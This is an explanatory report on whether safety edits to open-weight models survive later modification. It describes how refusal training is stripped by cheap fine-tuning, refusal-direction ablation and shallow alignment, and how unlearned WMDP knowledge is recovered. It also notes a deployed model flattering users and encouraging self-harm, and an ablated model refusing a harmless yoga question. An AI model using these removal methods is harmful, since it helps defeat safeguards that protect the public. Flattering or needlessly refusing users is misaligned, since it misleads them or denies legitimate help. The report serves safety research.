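# Can safety edits to openly released AI models survive later modification?

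## What is a safety edit to released weights, and what would it mean for one to survive?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, developers often make safety edits, which are changes meant to stop a language model from helping with a weapon, for example, or an image generator from drawing nudity. Anyone who downloads the model can then change it again without asking the developer, and usually without the developer knowing. Whether the safety edit still works afterwards depends a great deal on who makes the later changes and how much effort they put in.

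### Weights and their release

A language model or an image generator is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, found by training, that determine what the function computes. The language model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They fit in a 60.8-gibibyte file, about the size of a large video game, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

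Companies can keep a model private or offer it through an app or an API. Some also let customers train it further on the company's own servers, where the company can inspect the training data and refuse a job. A company that publishes the weights loses this control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), anyone can then download, study, modify, share and use them on their own computers. Most such models are not open source in the usual sense, since the developer keeps the training code and data. Some come with restrictive licenses, but these do little to prevent misuse because people who want to misuse a model can ignore them.

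Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Releasing its weights lets people who could never pay that adapt the model to a minority language or to medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. These benefits depend on the same access that lets someone remove a safeguard.

A developer cannot take back released weights. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but copies saved or uploaded elsewhere keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on the company's own computers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored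 the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights do.

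### Fine-tuning and the three kinds of edit

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Researchers often report how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a safeguard as a number of these steps. The same procedure that teaches a model to summarize contracts can also teach it to refuse requests, or to stop refusing them.

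LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with less memory and far fewer trained weights. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, P and Q, so the model computes with W + PQ and training changes only P and Q. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a P and Q of rank 8 together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, with results about as good as full fine-tuning.

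Refusal training trains a model to decline harmful requests that it could otherwise fulfill. Typically the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or lets it generate answers and rewards refusals. The knowledge needed to fulfill those requests remains in the model after this training.

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer chooses a forget set, such as expert-level material on pathogens, and a retain set of material the model should still know. Training then lowers the model's performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set.

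Concept erasure applies the same idea to image generators, most of which are now diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until an image matching the prompt is left. Erasure edits the model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content, usually by retraining part of it to treat a prompt for that concept as a prompt for something else.

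### Safeguards inside the weights and beside them

People who use a chatbot over the internet rarely deal with the weights alone. The company may run separate programs to screen requests before they reach the model and to screen its answers, and staff can close the accounts of people who misuse the service. A developer can publish such filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think them valuable for operators who want them. But a person running the model at home can leave them out, which takes no training, no data and hardly any skill.

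OpenAI similarly says that once it has released the gpt-oss weights, it can't add mitigations or revoke access, and that businesses building on gpt-oss may have to add their own versions of the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. Only a safeguard inside the weights is included in every copy, which is why so much research has gone into making edits to the weights last.

Tampering means a change to a model's weights, or to its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer), that weakens its safeguards, intentionally or not. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, are a separate problem because they leave the weights unchanged and can work on closed models too.

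### The problem in symbols

Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model. The developer applies a safety edit E and publishes the result. Somebody else then applies an adaptation A:

θ₁ = E(θ₀), the released model

θ₂ = A(θ₁) = A(E(θ₀)), the adapted model

The developer can test θ₁ for as long as they like, but any harm may come from θ₂, which does not exist at the time of release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, when they planned the safety tests for gpt-oss at OpenAI. They objected that developers usually reported how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would use a modified version.

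To say whether the safeguard holds in θ₂, two measurements are needed. Let H(θ) be a harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, for how fully a model's answers serve harmful requests. The usual judge for language models, StrongREJECT, considers whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing. (For unlearning, H would be accuracy on questions about the forgotten subject; for concept erasure, how often the erased thing turns up in the pictures.) Let C(θ) be a score on a test of general ability. An adaptation has removed the safeguard if

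H(θ₂) > φ and C(θ₂) ≥ (1 − ε) · C(θ₁)

where φ is the most harmfulness the developer will accept and ε is the share of ability a modifier is willing to lose. A safeguard survives a given attack budget if no adaptation within that budget meets both conditions.

A single successful attack refutes the claim that no adaptation can undo a safety edit. Failed attacks do not prove the claim, because the next person may choose other data or another training schedule. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a safeguard tamper-resistant when its safety score stays high across a broad range of strong attacks. A laboratory can measure this, but people may disagree about how broad the range should be and how strong the attacks should be.

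The edit must also keep the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get excellent tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise. So C(θ₁) has to stay close to C(θ₀). *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition stability and adds two others. Generalization means that the defense must hold against harmful examples the defender never saw, and trainability means that harmless fine-tuning should work about as well as before. Rosati and colleagues mark trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but they expect that people with innocent purposes would then start removing the safeguard to get their work done.

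*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) gives a stricter definition for a much simpler setting, in which the attacker trains only a linear layer on top of features that a linear model has already extracted. The harmful task must be harder to learn from those features than from the raw data, so the attacker would be better off without the released model. No one has a comparable guarantee for a large language model, but the definition is useful for describing complete success.

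### Who moves first

The developer makes a safety edit once, before release, and anyone else can then modify the finished weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of defenses on this asymmetry. It assumes an attacker who has full access to the weights and chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates.

Training a safeguard for longer before release does not help much, because the developer's effort is fixed on release day, while an attacker can keep training. If a safeguard holds for 500 steps, the attacker can run 5,000. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a remark from earlier work on attacks against image classifiers: there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations of an attack but not 1,000. Resistance up to some number of steps should therefore be judged by how much money and time those steps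 take. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and they see making removal onerous as the realistic aim.

### Why a broken model does not count

Leaving out the condition on C(θ₂) can make an attack look far more successful than it was. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 open-weight language models and searched for the training settings that raised the harmfulness score most. When they put no limit on lost ability, the settings they found sometimes badly damaged the model. One model with about eight billion weights fell from 59% to 18% correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It scored as harmful, but it is doubtful that it could have given anyone practical help. Zloczower and colleagues likewise say that a model which has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness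 does not give the attacker what they wanted.

Hossain and colleagues allowed the model's general ability to fall by at most 10% from its score before tampering. This limit is a convention, and relaxing it to 20% let them reach still higher harmfulness scores. They concede that some attacks may not need to preserve general ability, which seems right. Someone who wants one narrow kind of output, such as one sort of picture, may not care if the model becomes bad at everything else. Requiring the model to keep its general ability is much more reasonable when the attacker wants help with a long technical project, where the model must reason and catch mistakes.

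### Four tests of survival

Whether a safety edit survives can be judged only after specifying who will modify the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers too often don't state who they assume the adversary is, so two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while picturing very different people. Zhang proposes describing adversaries by six attributes, including skill, money (five tiers, from under $1,000 to over $10 million) and time (from less than a day to more than six months). Four cases are enough for judging safety edits.

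Some modifications are ordinary adaptation, as when a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records or a hobbyist compresses one to fit on a laptop. Neither is trying to remove the safeguard, but they can still damage it, which Hossain and colleagues call accidental tampering. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability. Casper and colleagues list compression and merging two models among the changes that can impair safety. This kind of failure is in some ways worse than one caused by an attacker, because whoever modified the model may publish the weakened version in good faith.

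In the case of **cheap removal**, one person sets out to remove the safeguard with public data, rented hardware and less than $1,000, Zhang's lowest cost tier. The number of training steps a model withstands can be a badly misleading measure here. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the difficulty of obtaining suitable training data would slow anyone down. Skill is not much of a barrier either. Although Zhang puts direct manipulation of weights in the second-highest of five skill tiers, one capable person can upload the result for everyone else. Thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

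**Well-funded removal.** Wallace and colleagues considered an adversary for gpt-oss that has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. Such a group can switch off refusals and also train the model to be better at the dangerous task than it was at release. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the teaching of new skills as well as the recovery of old ones.

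**Removal without limit.** Rosati and colleagues distinguish weak resistance, where removal takes more training than the attacker's budget allows, from strong resistance, where harmfulness never passes the threshold φ, no matter how much the attacker trains. Only strong resistance passes this test, and if Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any edit, no edit to a useful model will pass. The test is still useful because terms like "permanently removed" imply this standard.

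In practice, there is a limit to the attacker effort that a safety edit needs to withstand. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that is about $4.2 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their adversary. Computing costs alone would therefore do little to stop a well-funded modifier from training a model of that size from scratch. The expertise and data required, and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run, are larger obstacles.

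## How easily is refusal training removed from a language model?

Refusal training is easy to remove. In 2023, three groups of researchers showed that a short, cheap fine-tuning run could make a refusal-trained model answer most harmful requests, and the cost has fallen since. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal training too, even when the people doing it mean no harm.

### What refusal training leaves in place

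A language model is first trained to predict text from a large collection of documents. The resulting base model already has most of the finished model's knowledge but does not consistently refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to a base version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the version that Meta had trained to refuse gave almost none.

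Refusal training leaves the knowledge behind those answers intact. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. A Llama model with 405 billion weights got 85% of the biology questions right both before and after the researchers removed its safeguards, but its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 3% to 80%. The researchers removed the safeguards with only 51 training examples, far too few to teach a model that much biology.

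Safety training may still change how a model produces harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared a base model of eight billion weights with its safety-trained version, deleting selected weights from each. For the same small loss of usefulness, the deletions cut harmful output by up to 92% in the safety-trained version and 48% in the base model. This suggests that safety training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights, where it remains available unless someone deletes them.

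### The 2023 experiments

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models from five organizations on 100 harmful questions with full answers, which took about one GPU-hour. They then tested each model on 200 harmful questions from three categories excluded from the training. The original models broke their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of these questions, and the fine-tuned models on 98% to 99.5%. By comparison, the developers had used 70,000 to 200,000 examples to make the models safe, where the number is known.

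Training the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 50 harmful examples produced a violation rate of 93%, and 100 examples produced 99.5%. Although the examples were all in English, the altered model's violation rate was 98.5% on questions in Chinese and 92.5% on questions in French. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell from 55.8 to 55.1, well within the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow.

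Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples made models give far more harmful answers. They measured the share of answers that an AI judge gave the worst of five harm ratings. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, that share rose from 0.3% to 50% after five training steps on ten examples, and to 80.3% after training on 50 examples. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its own servers. Fine-tuning it on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

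OpenAI screened customers' training data at the time, which nobody does for open-weight models, but its screening flagged none of the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues then taught the model to be obedient with ten examples that contained nothing harmful, which brought the rate to 87.3%.

These models were mostly small. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used LoRA on a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the altered model refused five (0.6%). Its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 62% to 63%. They did not release the altered weights or the training data.

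The three sets of percentages measure somewhat different things. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, but a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Qi and colleagues used the strictest criterion, which may partly explain why their figures for Llama 2 are lower. All three studies used models that are weak by today's standards, and Lermen and colleagues thought the scope for misusing them was limited. The studies established that refusal training could be removed cheaply, but the harm somebody could do with the resulting model depended on the information it could provide.

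Removal soon became even cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the refusals from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Somewhat newer models have not resisted removal noticeably better. In tests for *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to make Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answer 72% to 79% of harmful requests, and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost its refusals in much the same way.

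### Losing refusals by accident

Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at a job. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested how this affects refusals by training models on popular datasets of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests whose answers received the worst rating rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to between 12% and 19% for the small Llama 2 model. Deliberate attacks cause a much larger increase, but people doing ordinary training would have had no reason to check whether refusals had weakened.

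Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than other harmful requests, and larger, less careful training updates weakened refusals further. Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 500 such examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%.

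Further training barely weakens refusal for some combinations of model and task. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to summarize conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised the rate for Gemma, a Google model of similar size, only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on school math problems barely affected either model.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which produced 138 versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. With LoRA, training on two collections of general instructions typically added 22 points, and training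 on a collection of coding instructions added 15. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, but math training added 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Full fine-tuning, tested on two models, weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and those models ended up answering 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

Whether refusal survives further training depends partly on the data. In one example, a model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions, but it still refused after the same amount of training on math problems instead.

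The 84 out of 138 figure depends on the data Cao and colleagues chose, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in the world. It does show that the problem persists in models released well after Llama 2. Results also vary by chance: when they repeated a run with only the random seed changed, the results typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A company that checks one fine-tuned version therefore can't assume that the next one, trained on the same data, will refuse as reliably.

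Fine-tuning on safe responses can also weaken a model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models on responses that had passed a safety filter, many of which were refusals. After training on fifty of these responses, a Llama model with eight billion weights complied with 74% of requests about biological weapons, up from almost none. An attacker could exploit this weakness. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that affected the model in similar ways to harmful ones and found that training on them weakened its safeguards.

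### Refusals act mainly on the first few words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each choice depends on the request and on everything written so far. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h, made up of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, to a request x is therefore a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Refusal training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token very unlikely. The probability of the rest of the answer, given that first token, may stay as high as it was in the base model. In 2024, Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and gathered evidence that current refusal training works largely this way.

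Qi and colleagues found that the Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests. When they gave the base model, which had no refusal training, an apologetic opening to continue from, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%, so a few words of apology had most of the effect of Meta's safety training. When they gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. They also compared the two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

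Refusal training is likely to change mainly the start of a model's answers. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, since hardly anyone would write half of a dangerous answer and then decline to finish it. When developers instead reward or penalize the model's own answers, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful passage, so the training has little chance to correct one.

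This also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so quickly. For each token of the target answer, fine-tuning applies a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the penalty, while one with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. In a refusal-trained model, the opening tokens of a harmful answer are very unlikely, so they produce the largest penalties and the largest corrections. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and its predictions changed most at the beginning of the answer.

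If the first tokens matter this much, limiting changes to them during fine-tuning should protect the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for the rest. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on conversation summaries, it answered 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and it summarized about as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence for their explanation, but the penalty works as a safeguard only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to use it, or if a company runs the training for its customers. Even then it may not be enough, because *Safety Offset Learning* cites an attack by Kazdan and colleagues that gets past defenses covering only the start of a response.

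A developer can also train a model to turn back partway through a harmful answer. When Qi and colleagues did this with Llama 2, the model continued harmfully after five tokens of a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. A different training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made harmful text 2.7 times harder to produce well into an answer than standard training did. Refusals therefore don't have to be shallow. Qi and colleagues' deeper version held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Shallowness makes removal faster, but it can't be the only reason removal works.

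### Refusals depend on a small part of the model's internal state

As a model reads a request, its activations at each point form a list of thousands of numbers. The list gives a position in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers, which may be strongly present for one request and absent for another.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal state. Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and otherwise left them working much as before. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could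 be dangerous. The suppression can be made permanent by editing the weights directly, which avoids even the small cost of a fine-tuning run.

The edit did not fully remove refusal in every model. The altered version of the small Llama 2 model answered 79.9% of harmful test requests without its standard safety instructions, but 22.6% when it received them at the start of each conversation. Anyone running the model privately can leave the instructions out, so they give little protection, but the difference suggests that refusal did not depend only on the one direction.

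Later studies make the word "single" in the original title look too strong. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that many directions can control refusal and that together they span several dimensions, according to *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those where the model lacks an ability. It found that each kind had its own direction, though all of them drew on a shared core. The practical conclusion still holds because refusal occupies a very small part of what goes on inside a model, which makes it easier to disable without damaging the rest.

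### Recognizing harm without refusing it

In 2023, Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning on harmless data might weaken a model's safety because the model forgets its safety training or because being helpful conflicts with being harmless. If forgetting were the cause, a fine-tuned model might no longer detect that a request was harmful.

For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and sorts harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe worked as well as it had on the original models in all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the probe typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened, and the signal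 was weaker in models that answered more harmful requests.

So the models still registered harm while reading, but less of that information reached the point where the answer starts. This fits the evidence about opening words, since the model picks its first token there. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis of training to reach a similar view, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognizing harm to refusing it. On this view, refusals should be fairly easy to restore as well as to lose. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it.

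A probe can show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against forgetting, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations that remain possible, including that safety behavior is concentrated in a small share of the weights, and that a model tends to revert toward its original training, which used far more data than its safety training. More than one of these could be true.

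### The gap between guarded and unguarded models

If refusal training hides an ability without removing it, the loss of refusals should matter more in a more capable model. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure this. They multiply two numbers, the share of WMDP questions that a model gets right and the share of dangerous requests with which it complies, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between the unguarded and guarded versions:

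gap = (accuracy × compliance) unguarded − (accuracy × compliance) guarded

They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The table gives their biology results for the Llama models, with safeguards removed by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Weights | Biology questions right (unguarded) | Compliance, guarded | Compliance, unguarded | Safety gap |
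|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap in compliance between the guarded and unlocked versions roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Testing only the guarded versions would have missed this, because most of them score close to zero regardless of size. The gap dips once, at 70 billion weights, because the guarded version of that model already complied with 18% of the requests, so removing its refusal training had less effect.

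The smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of dangerous biology requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the smallest one comply less. The gap between guarded and unguarded scores grew from about 0.03 in the model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.60 in the model with 72 billion. More than half of that growth came from the larger model refusing more requests when guarded. A wide gap can therefore mean that a model knows more, that its developer trained it well to refuse, or both. The unguarded score is more useful for judging the danger of a release, and in both families it was higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

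That score is a rough measure. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize a right answer, and random guessing among four options scores about 25%. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins.

The method of removal also affects how useful the resulting model is, though the apparent damage can depend on which ability researchers measure. Fine-tuning on harmful examples barely changed the eight-billion-weight Llama's WMDP scores, but the rated quality of its answers to ordinary trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. For the 405-billion-weight model, that rating fell only from 97% to 92%. Suppressing the refusal direction in the eight-billion-weight model left quality almost unchanged, at 92%, and raised compliance with biological weapons requests to 98%.

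Tests have given little sign that refusals are harder to remove from larger models. In preliminary runs, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion weights about as easy to tamper with as ones with eight billion. These experiments are less informative about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The extra text might give a model another chance to refuse a harmful request, or it might give fine-tuning one more thing to disrupt. Four of the models that Cao and colleagues tested, all from the Qwen3 family, can reason in this way, but the researchers switched the feature off in at least three of them, so the results for those models apply only to direct answers.

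## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge or only hide it?

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge, so that no prompt could extract instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and anyone fine-tuning the model would have to find the missing information and teach it from scratch. But the unlearning methods researchers have tested mostly leave the knowledge in the weights, where a few steps of fine-tuning can recover it.

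### The WMDP benchmark

The standard test for this kind of unlearning is WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure the safety gap. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the released version has 3,668 questions, including 1,273 about biology and 1,987 about computer security.

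A public test can't include the most dangerous facts, so the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to them, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. They also removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

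After successful unlearning, a model should do no better on WMDP than guessing (about 25%) and should keep its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, now usually called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which researchers still use as a baseline. It needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers on the subjects WMDP covers, and the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles. The method does not train on the test questions, because the aim is to remove a whole subject, not just the answers to particular questions.

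A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to produce meaningless activations there when it reads text from the forget set, and its usual activations when it reads text from the retain set. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as:

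L = average over forget text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Here M(t) is the list of activations at token t in the model being trained, and M₀(t) is the corresponding list in the original model. The vector u is a fixed list of random numbers, and c sets its size. The double bars with the exponent stand for squared distance.

The first term is small when every token of dangerous text produces the same noise, c·u. The second is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before. α weights the second term relative to the first. In one version of their paper, Li and colleagues call the method CUT and replace the random target with one meant to represent a novice's level of knowledge, but they keep the two-part structure.

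Later layers then receive noise in place of information about the question, so the model can't work out the answer. Łucki and colleagues describe the result as a kind of switch: once the model detects a hazardous term, its activations stay distorted for the rest of the prompt, and it tends to write gibberish. Neither term of the loss measures whether a fact is still stored in the weights. Li and colleagues found that changing the weights of just three layers was enough, which leaves most of the model as it was.

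Judging by the model's answers, the method worked well. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, the CUT version lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer security questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues then looked for hidden knowledge. Probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak prompts on a larger model. The search succeeded on the original version in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, they ran this search on only two questions and proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their weights private. Łucki and colleagues note that the original work had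 already found that fine-tuning could easily disable the protection.

### Getting the knowledge back without teaching it

Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning differs from refusal training once an attacker has the weights. They compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B. One was trained with RMU and another with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability a model assigns to the answers in the forget set. The third was trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. The original model got 64.4% of the biology questions right. The table shows each altered version's accuracy before and after four kinds of attack.

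| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Suppressing directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The ten examples came from general biology and did not cover the forgotten material, and ten examples of any kind could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. The other three attacks involve no further training. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy by 24 points, which is hard to explain unless the remaining weights still contained the knowledge.

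The optimized text is a type of prompt attack that had failed against RMU in the original tests. It succeeded after Łucki and colleagues adapted it to how RMU works. They conclude more generally that a safeguard needs testing by people who have studied it and are trying to break it.

RMU was easier to undo than refusal training in all four rows. NPO held up better, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points before any attack. Fine-tuning on 1,000 unrelated examples fully restored the biology score for all three versions.

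Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can overstate what an attacker gets. With some of the optimized texts, the RMU model picked the right options but still could not hold a conversation. When it could converse, its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Fine-tuning seems to do less damage, since training on ten examples changed MMLU scores by less than two points.

### Relearning from harmless text

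An unlearned model can also recover lost knowledge from harmless public information. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) unlearned the WMDP subjects from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs about related topics, as basic as an explanation of what influenza is. They checked that the paragraphs contained no direct answers to the test questions.

They removed the multiple-choice options from 70 questions so that the model had to write its own answers, which another language model rated from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the forget set less likely. It rose to 6.2, close to the original model's score, after fine-tuning on the harmless paragraphs. Some of the answers contained dangerous detail that was not in those paragraphs.

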